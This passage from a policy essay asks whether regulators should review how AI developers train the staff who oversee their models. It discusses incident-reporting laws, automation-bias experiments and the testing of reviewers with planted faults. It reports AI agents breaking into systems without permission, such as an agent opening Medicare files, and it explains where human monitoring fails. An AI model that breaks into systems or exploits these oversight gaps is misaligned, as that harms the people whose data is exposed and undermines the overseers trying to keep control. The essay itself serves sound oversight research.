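The act's separate rules for general-purpose models fit these companies better. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to make particular people responsible for managing risk and to give them enough resources. Their evaluation teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for, such as biological weapons.

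A company would struggle to keep these promises with badly trained staff. But the company decides who is qualified, and the code sets no course or examination for people who review flagged actions or stop a training run. The company sends its safety framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask questions and investigate, but the company doesn't need the office's approval before putting the framework into effect. This is a little like the railways' system of filing a plan and starting at once, except that a railway has to describe its training courses.

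The code is more specific about reporting, giving a company five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. The code might not have applied, because the model was unreleased and the breach happened outside Europe, but a similar deadline would have forced staff to decide much sooner whom to tell.

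### American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both this law and the EU's rules, and in some cases applies to models deployed only internally. A company therefore relies partly on its oversight staff to keep its published promises, but the law leaves their training to the company.

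The law comes closest to defining their job in its whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish these employees for reporting certain serious dangers. Such an employee could warn the state that her colleagues were unprepared for an emergency, if she thought the danger serious enough. Her warning could be a useful substitute for official review because she knows how well the training works in practice, though she might not recognise gaps in her own training.

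California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, because the law's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a much higher risk of catastrophe, whereas the agent had opened files of health statistics.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the usual reporting time to 72 hours. The short deadline gives companies a reason to train staff to recognise reportable incidents quickly. But a company that trained nobody would break the rule only when it missed a report, and officials might never learn of an incident the company failed to recognise.

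Illinois will add annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. If a company had committed in its published framework to training incident staff every six months, an auditor could ask for the records, but without a commitment on training the auditor might have nothing to check. The auditor would mainly review what the company had already done.

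Federal law adds little. Tam describes several bills in Congress that would require independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

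The accord is voluntary. It resembles the nuclear industry's turn to self-regulation after Three Mile Island, but it is much weaker so far because no regulator like the NRC backs it.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has not passed a law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including controls on model training and internal deployment, and a power to stop. None of its ten headings is about the competence of the people who would have to use these controls.

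Australia's plans go further because of the Medicare breach. On 10 November 2026 the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. They include keeping security controls throughout development, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law, set a start date or defined "rapidly".

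None of the six duties is about staff training, although the eventual law could include it under security controls or risk management. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider options for reforming criminal law. One suggestion is a new offence for companies that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct their models engaged in. That would give companies a reason to train oversight staff and keep good records, because a court might well treat training as a reasonable step, though it would assess the training only after the harm had occurred.

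According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee's final report recommends placing independent evaluators inside developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. An evaluator could watch how well staff respond to alerts, which would be much more informative than reading a training plan. The committee would also stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain information it has to report, though regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found. This protection might have made the Medicare email easier to send, and it would reduce the incentive to hide bad news that Boeing had with the 737 MAX.

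The government's announcement did prompt one call for competence requirements, from the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers. The society asked for "clear capability requirements" for people who independently test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Because the request mainly concerned outside testers and investigators, an evaluator placed inside a developer might have to prove her competence, while an employee with the power to stop a training run would need only the company's assurance that he was competent.

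## Whether people can be trained and tested to oversee AI

A company can honestly vouch for that employee only if overseeing AI is a skill that can be learned and measured. Reactor instructors know what to teach about a leaking pressuriser because engineers understand how it behaves. Nobody has an equally settled account of what to teach someone who reads an AI agent's records to decide whether something has gone wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well people check AI output and what helps them improve. Most participants were students, programmers or doctors, and no published experiment seems to have tested a developer's own oversight staff.

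### What people miss when they check an AI's work

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer makes an error of commission by clearing a harmful action because the monitor rated it harmless, and an error of omission by never looking at a harmful action because the monitor didn't flag it.

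*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to overseeing an agent. In it, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed visibly in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Although the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

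Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants checked something relevant to the requirements in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't understand what the evidence on the screen meant, much like the crew at Three Mile Island.

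This suggests that a training plan could include practice in asking how a piece of work might be wrong, devising a check that would give a different result if it were, and interpreting that result.

Trainees would also need to know the work they oversee. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

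Medical studies also suggest that knowing the subject only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

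Oversight staff may do better than these figures suggest, because they have more reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

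But motivation isn't enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that usually gave wrong answers. Paying participants for good answers raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent that people achieved without AI.

Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A company that makes its reviewers fill in a long form for every suspicious record should expect fewer reports, even if it trains them well.

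### What courses, feedback and explanations change

Courses about AI have a mixed record. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what AI models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but the planted errors clearly still misled some of them.

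Shorter lessons have done no better in some experiments. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some secondary-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time. They followed the wrong advice 52 per cent of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text were more likely to ignore correct advice. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), a lesson on AI had no significant effect on how accurately people ranked items for surviving an emergency.

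The best result comes from a workshop in which pupils practised checking a chatbot's answers. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Some had spent two hours learning how chatbots fail and checking whether a chatbot's answers did what they had asked. Two days later, all the pupils worked on science problems that the workshop had not covered. After using a vague question likely to produce a poor answer, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

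The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and two days is a short test of memory. Still, the result fits older research on safety training, in which people learned more from practice than from lectures. A reviewer of a training plan should probably give little weight to twenty hours of slides about the limits of AI, and ask how many faulty records each trainee will work through.

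Trainees also need to find out when they were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss puzzles about physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant. Before the final puzzle, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow the helpful assistants 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Participants who never learned the answers were no warier of the unhelpful assistants, following them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful ones 38 per cent.

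Oversight staff often get no feedback of this kind. An employee who clears a harmful action may hear nothing more about it, or hear only weeks or months later, as when OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Experience alone might therefore teach her little about which records to suspect.

Feedback seems to have helped the programmers too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. In the second round, more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every participant got the feedback and there was no comparison group.

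AI explanations are less reliable aids. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed wrong AI labels less often than online workers did, but this advantage disappeared when the AI gave only its reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can check an explanation that names the exact file an agent opened, unlike a fluent account of the agent's good intentions.

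The same paper notes that people rely less on a wrong answer if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. A company could have reviewers write down their own verdict on a record before they open the monitor's rating. This would slow them down, so it might suit only the most serious cases.

### Why people miss rare faults

In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, such as a hammer. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool gave up looking sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

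Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people searching for rare targets could tell them from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but were less willing to report them. If the same is true of oversight staff, a reviewer might know what a dangerous action looks like and still pass over it after a long run of harmless records, and more lessons on dangerous actions wouldn't fix this.

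Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that people get used to pressing "no", and found that they missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. But in 2009 Michael Van Wert and colleagues used harder images that resembled luggage, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained American airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

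Someone reviewing an agent's record may have several minutes and can go back, unlike someone glancing at an image. The coding experiment provides only weak evidence that rarity matters in this kind of review too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the true difference could be much smaller.

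An automatic monitor changes how often the people reviewing its alerts see real faults. Reviewers should stay alert if half of the alerts are real, because they find problems all the time. If only one alert in a hundred is real, they face the same conditions as the people who missed 30 per cent of the tools. Reducing false alarms might then improve reviewers' performance more than another week of training, provided that the monitor doesn't also drop real problems.

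### Planted threats at airports and in agents' records

Real threats are rare, so airports test screeners with artificial ones, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the image or misses it, a message then tells her it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that ordinary work doesn't give them, and the airport gets a score for each person.

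Laboratory work supports the idea that people can be trained to oversee AI. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways of keeping people alert to rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback worked, and people kept up their performance during the next stretch of rare targets without feedback.

But a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee a safe checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers also had to get past body scanners and hand searches, which the planted images don't test. A company that tested its AI reviewers only on flagged records might also be surprised by a breach that began elsewhere.

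Researchers have already planted errors in AI output to test the people who check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They often noticed an error without changing their own rating. A test for oversight staff should therefore also record what reviewers do after noticing an error, since oversight requires them to act on it.

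*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues for regularly planting faults in the AI-written software that people review, because experts lose vigilance when a machine is reliably right. Planting faults in agents' records would be harder than planting them in airport X-rays. Software can add a gun to the image of almost any bag, but an agent's record may run to thousands of steps, and every later step has to be consistent with the planted one. If the agent appears to open a private file, its later steps should show it using what it found. A developer could get more convincing records by inducing an agent to misbehave in a sealed test environment and slipping the whole record into the reviewers' queue.

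*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents as they work. A test of that skill would have to take place while the agent is running and measure whether the employee stopped it in time.

A planted breach could also cause real disruption if a reviewer spots it. An airport screener learns within moments that the gun wasn't real, but an oversight employee who thinks she has found a breach might halt an expensive training run or phone a foreign government. Somebody would have to reveal the test before she did, so the test couldn't cover the response to a suspected breach, which is the stage at which OpenAI's staff went wrong in the Medicare case. The company could practise that stage separately, in an exercise where everyone knows the breach is invented.

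### How many planted faults a test needs

If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, the chance that she catches *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 faults and 4.7 per cent for 29. So if a reviewer catches 29 out of 29, an examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that she misses fewer than 10 per cent. To show that she misses fewer than 1 per cent, she must catch 299 in a row, the point at which 0.99ⁿ falls below 5 per cent.

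The test must also include sound records, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by reporting every record. The table assumes that each record takes ten minutes to read, about as long as the programmers spent on tasks where they caught the defect. It compares an examination in which half the records are faulty with a test hidden in ordinary work, where one record in 100 is faulty and the reviewer reads 13 records a day.

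| Miss rate to rule out | Correct detections in a row | Length of an examination | Length of a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | About 10 hours | About 1 working year |
| 5% or more | 59 | About 20 hours | About 2 working years |
| 1% or more | 299 | About 100 hours | About 10 working years |

The examination is quick, but it makes faults common, and people are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. The hidden test is more realistic but might take longer than the reviewer stays in the job. A company could compromise by planting a fault in every tenth record, but the test would still be easier than real work.

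If a perfect score is required, a reviewer who misses only 1 per cent of faults would also fail the 29-fault test about a quarter of the time. The examiner can instead use 46 faults and allow one miss. This gives the same assurance about the 10 per cent limit, and the same reviewer would pass 92 per cent of the time. Unlimited retakes would remove that assurance, because a poor reviewer would eventually pass by luck.

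Companies can show much more about a group of reviewers than about any one of them. If ten reviewers each caught all 30 of their planted faults, the 300 detections would be good evidence that the group as a whole misses fewer than 1 per cent of such faults. Companies would also learn a lot about the course the reviewers took. But one of the ten might still miss 5 per cent, since such a person has about a one in five chance of catching 30 in a row. Testing can realistically weed out individuals who miss many faults, but it can't certify that someone almost never misses one.

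These findings apply only to faults like the planted ones. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so the choice of faults largely determines the score. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55 per cent of the largest planted errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. Test writers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and a company that needs its staff to pass has a reason to plant easy ones. Nuclear companies that wrote their own licensing examinations had much the same incentive.

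Developers can make the test more realistic by using records of agents that broke into other systems, with the details changed so that staff don't recognise them. They could also leave some types of fault out of the course and use them only in the test, to see whether trainees can find faults they haven't been shown. Neither method covers a kind of failure that has never happened.

### When the model changes or knows more than the reviewer

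A reviewer's knowledge of a particular model may soon be out of date. The doctors in the 2025 trial used GPT-4o, and a later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1. A reviewer who had learned the older model's usual mistakes might look for them in the newer one and miss different ones. A reactor operator can use what she knows about the pressuriser for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, long before a hidden test could measure a reviewer's skill.

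Training could teach methods that don't depend on the model. For example, checking a refund against an equal charge would expose the same mistake whichever model wrote the code. Deciding whom to call after a breach changes even less from one model to the next. The French pupils applied what they had learned to problems they had not practised, which is mildly encouraging, though they used similar chatbots throughout.

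The company can also retest its staff with each new model. At ten hours each, retesting a team of 20 would take about 200 hours, which a large developer could easily spare. Writing the test would be harder, because nobody knows a new model's typical faults in its first weeks of use. The company might have to start with a rough test and limit what the model may do until it has found enough real faults to write a better test.

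Other work may be beyond the reviewer's ability. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants got 55 per cent right unaided and 71 per cent after talking to an AI model. The model alone got 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They knew the model was usually right, but they could not tell well enough when it was wrong.

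Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that participants had probably succeeded partly because they had information the model lacked. This advantage shrinks as models improve. The models in both experiments are now old, so oversight has presumably become harder for reviewers with no special knowledge of the subject.

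Better tools can help people oversee AI. In the later medical trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six patients using recommendations that were wrong in three cases. Half the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

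Tools can fail in the same way as the system they check. If all three models behind the traffic light make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and the doctor will have less reason to doubt it. An assistant may also repeat the reviewer's errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, the more mistakes people made in their first ranking, the more mistakes the assistant made in its advice. A training plan that relies on a tool should therefore include practice on cases where the tool is wrong, much as the reactor operators needed practice with a misleading light.

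Adding a second reviewer helps least with the faults that are hardest to spot. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 75 per cent chance of spotting a fault, at least one will spot it 94 per cent of the time. If each has only an 8 per cent chance, at least one will spot it 15 per cent of the time.

How much these limits matter depends on the oversight job. An employee can notice that an agent has opened a website without permission without understanding the agent's mathematics, and a company can probably teach and test that skill quite well. Judging whether a new model's safety evaluation is sound may take as much expertise as designing the evaluation. For that job, the company should first hire people who understand the subject, because a short course won't replace that understanding.

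## Whether AI developers' training plans should be reviewed in advance

To approve an AI developer's staff training plan, a regulator would have to judge both lessons on handling emergencies and lessons on the faults of a model that the company finished last week. It would not have the decades of experience that the NRC has with reactor crews. Many people want governments to regulate AI more like nuclear power, but they have mostly not been thinking about staff training.

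### What writers on AI take from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many of them concern weapons, treaties or an international agency for AI. A newer group covers domestic regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. Several writers in this group want a single outside body to oversee developers. Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below preset limits. Hatz does not describe any of the 43 works as proposing that a regulator review how developers train their oversight staff.

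Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree on the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Most of the criticism matters less for staff training than for treaties. A government can easily find the offices of a company that sells AI to millions of people, even if it may struggle to find a secret project abroad. The critics' objection that AI advances quickly is harder to answer, because training plans can go out of date too.

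*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy as its closest comparison for a different reason, the scale of the possible harm. It also warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". A training plan could easily become such a procedure if the company wrote it mainly to satisfy a reviewer.

### Licences, assessors and off switches

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes national regulators that would license developers of frontier models and could prohibit dangerous capabilities. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation, in which a developer would have to satisfy the government with evidence before going ahead. Both proposals cover the company or its model, but include little about the people who monitor the model.

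*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes a little closer to advance review of training plans. It would have each large developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. A standing team of government examiners would inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. ARI proposes no rule on how the company should train its staff.

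The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require advance review of the qualifications of outside assessors rather than developers' own staff. Organisations that assess the largest developers would need a federal licence. To get one, they would have to submit a plan that included their assessors' technical qualifications, and an official would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

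Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to restrict their systems or shut them down in an emergency. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". That argument supports rehearsing a shutdown as much as building the switch, but the bill contains nothing about training the people who would use it.

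Nobody seems to have published a proposal for prior review of oversight staff's training specifically. The more likely reason is that specialists have been busy with the larger question of whether a government should be able to stop a model's release, though they may have considered the idea and found it weak.

OpenAI thinks AI developers' training plans should not be reviewed in advance, at least through the evaluation process it proposes. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI argues that the government must first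 build up CAISI's expertise, and that safety testing shouldn't depend on a single gatekeeper. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts this proposal with a framework that lets the government block or reverse a deployment.

Other critics fear that voluntary review will turn into licensing without a vote. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warned that testing might become a licence in practice because the order made the process classified. By August, ARI claimed that the administration regularly prevented releases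 on unspecified criteria. If ARI is right, companies already face a kind of veto, and a law that set out its grounds and time limits might be easier for them to accept.

Regulation could also protect the largest companies from new competitors. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobbied for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. He was not talking about staff training, but large companies could also use training rules to keep out competitors.

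Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues for OpenAI that safety rules should cover only the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems. ARI's plan would cover a company only if it had used a very large amount of computing on one model and spent at least $100 million in a year on training models. A hypothetical $2 million-a-year programme for oversight staff would add at most 2 per cent to that spending, which a newcomer could afford. The greater danger is that established companies would shape the standard around their own teams, and a newcomer with a better way to oversee its agents would have to copy them. A reviewer could reduce this danger by assessing what the staff can do and letting the company decide how to organise them.

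### The four premises at an AI developer

The first premise of the case for prior approval is that operators' actions can cause or prevent a catastrophe. The possible harm from advanced AI is large. The *FRONTIER Act* is concerned with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the premise also requires that a person be able to act in time to prevent the harm. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to close a valve. If an AI agent steals files in four minutes and the monitor alerts staff half an hour after the theft, even the best-trained reviewer can only deal with the consequences.

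People have more influence when harm builds up over days, or when someone must decide whether to give an agent internet access or restart a halted training run. The premise therefore holds for only some jobs at an AI developer.

Until barriers such as automatic blocks and test environments meant to contain agents improve a great deal, somebody will need to know what to do when they fail. Models from OpenAI and Google entered other organisations' systems without permission in 2026. Some people would put the effort into safer design instead. That would be right for a system as safe as the NRC's self-reliant plants, but no AI developer has publicly shown that its systems would pass anything like the tests for that class.

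Automation is also changing the job. ARI points out that human oversight of AI research shrinks as AI does more of the research. If an AI monitor makes most of the decisions, a regulator might learn more by testing the monitor than by reading the staff's training plan. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, explains that testing every human operator in depth would take too long, but that because people differ, they are less likely than copies of a program to all fail in the same way. A regulator could test a monitor on a million records, but every copy would miss the same ones. This is a reason to keep some people who can investigate without relying on the monitor, and to train them well.

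The second premise, that companies left alone train their operators too little, is plausible for AI developers for much the same reason as for nuclear companies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that manufacturers pay for serious product tests because their customers are usually the people a bad product would hurt. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are not the developer's customers. Developers also compete directly, unlike most American electricity companies in the 1980s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals can coordinate on safety, which suggests he doubts each company will do enough alone.

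Developers have reasons to take care, and OpenAI has paused training at its own expense. Lehane reports that the company has also written clearer rules for when staff should escalate a concern. But there are no published training plans to examine, so the premise remains unproven.

The third premise is that a reviewer can find serious faults before a company uses its plan. This is easier when there are few companies to review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance of frontier AI can focus on five to ten companies, assuming that progress continues to depend on huge amounts of computing power. If one official took two weeks to read each plan, ten plans would take 20 weeks, a lighter workload than the railway agency's.

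But small numbers also make it harder for the official to learn the job. After ten plans he would have seen every example in the industry, and each company might have divided the work differently. He would have no settled job description to compare the plans with and no accepted simulator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an evaluation of AI should measure is more contested than the standard for an airworthy plane. The official could spot a missing emergency contact but might not notice that a course taught staff to look for the wrong kind of deception.

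A regulator reviewing the plan would also depend on the company's honesty. *Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but warns that applicants may falsify experimental data. If a company's drills showed that its reviewers were slow to stop an agent, it would have some of the same incentive Boeing had to withhold information.

The speed of change most weakens the fourth premise, that finding faults early is worth the burden. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls auditing AI before deployment "a moving target". Suppose approval takes 30 days, the same as the voluntary model review, and the company replaces its model every four months. If staff could not use a new plan until the regulator approved it, each plan would be awaiting approval for a quarter of its useful life.

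The regulator can avoid much of this by dividing the plan in two. The rules on who may stop a system, how they practise stopping it and whom they must tell should stay much the same from model to model, so the regulator could approve them once. The company could then file the lessons on a particular model's faults and use them immediately. This would also focus the regulator's effort on the emergency procedure, where a gap could last for years, whereas a poor lesson about one model does harm for perhaps four months.

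Delay is still expensive. In the earlier calculation for an invented plant, reviewing the training plan was worth $5 million. If delaying an AI model cost $300 million a month, the same benefit would justify a delay of only about half a day. An AI catastrophe might do much more harm than one at the plant, which would justify a longer delay, but nobody knows the figures. The practical answer is to review the plan while the company is still building the model.

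A last objection is that developers should pause instead of training people to watch systems they don't understand. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival developers, posted support. If nobody can safely oversee the next generation of models, an approved training plan could be worse than none, because the developer might cite it as a reason to go ahead.

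Misuse is a real danger, so the regulator should state in every approval that it gives no opinion on whether the model is safe to run. But a pause in development would still require oversight staff, because existing models would continue to run and someone would have to decide when it was safe to resume. Reviewing ten training plans would also take very few people, so it would hardly compete with a pause for money, though it might compete for scarce experts' attention.

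### A plan for the on-call reviewer

Suppose a developer has one employee on duty overnight to read urgent alerts about its agents. She can suspend an agent, cut off its internet access or halt a training run. The developer sends the regulator a short training plan for this job. The plan and the comments below are invented.

| The company's plan | The regulator's likely comment |
|---|---|
| **Task:** read each urgent alert within ten minutes and stop the agent if necessary | "If necessary" is not a standard. List the events that require a stop, such as entering an outside system, and tell her to stop the agent if she is still unsure after ten minutes. |
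| **Workload:** up to nine alerts an hour | Nine ten-minute reviews take 90 minutes. Add a second reviewer, or suspend agents automatically when alerts pile up. |
| **Authority:** she may stop any system after consulting the duty manager, where practicable | She may wait for a manager who is asleep. Let her stop the system first, and promise not to punish an honest mistake. |
| **Teaching:** three days of classes, then 40 old records, half of them harmful | Include harmful records that the monitor rated harmless. Plant others in her ordinary shifts, where real ones will be rare. |
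| **Test:** 30 new records, 15 of them harmful; the pass mark is 24 correct | A candidate who recognises every harmless record can miss six harmful ones and pass. Set a separate pass mark for harmful records. |
| **Stop drill:** she describes the steps to an instructor | Make her carry them out on a test system, against the clock, including once when the main control fails. |
| **Warning outsiders:** the security team decides whom to tell | Name the person who decides, set a deadline and keep a list of emergency contacts. |
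| **Refresher:** every year, and within three months of a new model | Retest her before the new model gets internet access. |

This example shows what kind of knowledge the regulator needs, but not how often real plans are this weak, because the plan was invented to contain faults. Someone who trains control-room crews or hospital emergency teams could have made most of these comments. But choosing the harmful records requires much more knowledge of AI, as would reviewing a training plan for the person who judges a model's safety evaluation.

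The test has the same flaw as the NRC's licensing examinations before Three Mile Island, and a regulator could find it with simple arithmetic.

A regulator could adapt ARI's four-part test of meaningful human oversight, which ARI wrote for automated AI research. Its four parts are whether people can and do intervene before an AI system's work takes effect, whether they have time to assess it, whether they have enough information and resources to check that it is safe, and whether the procedures give them real control. The comments on workload and authority cover the second and fourth parts. For the third, the regulator should ask whether the on-call reviewer can open the agent's full record or sees only the monitor's summary.

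The first part may reveal a problem that no training can fix. If alerts reach her only after an agent has finished, her authority to stop it is almost useless. Reviewing her training could therefore lead the company to change the monitor, which would help more than any of the comments in the table.

A regulator with a veto should probably refuse this plan because of problems with the operator's authority, the test and the stop drill, but leave the length of the classes to the company. The company could correct all three problems within weeks. Even then, the regulator wouldn't know whether the operator would halt an expensive training run at three in the morning because of one odd record, and should state this plainly in the approval letter.

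### Five ways to review the training

Governments could check the on-call reviewer's preparation in at least five ways.

| Design | What it would catch | Cost in time | Expertise the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
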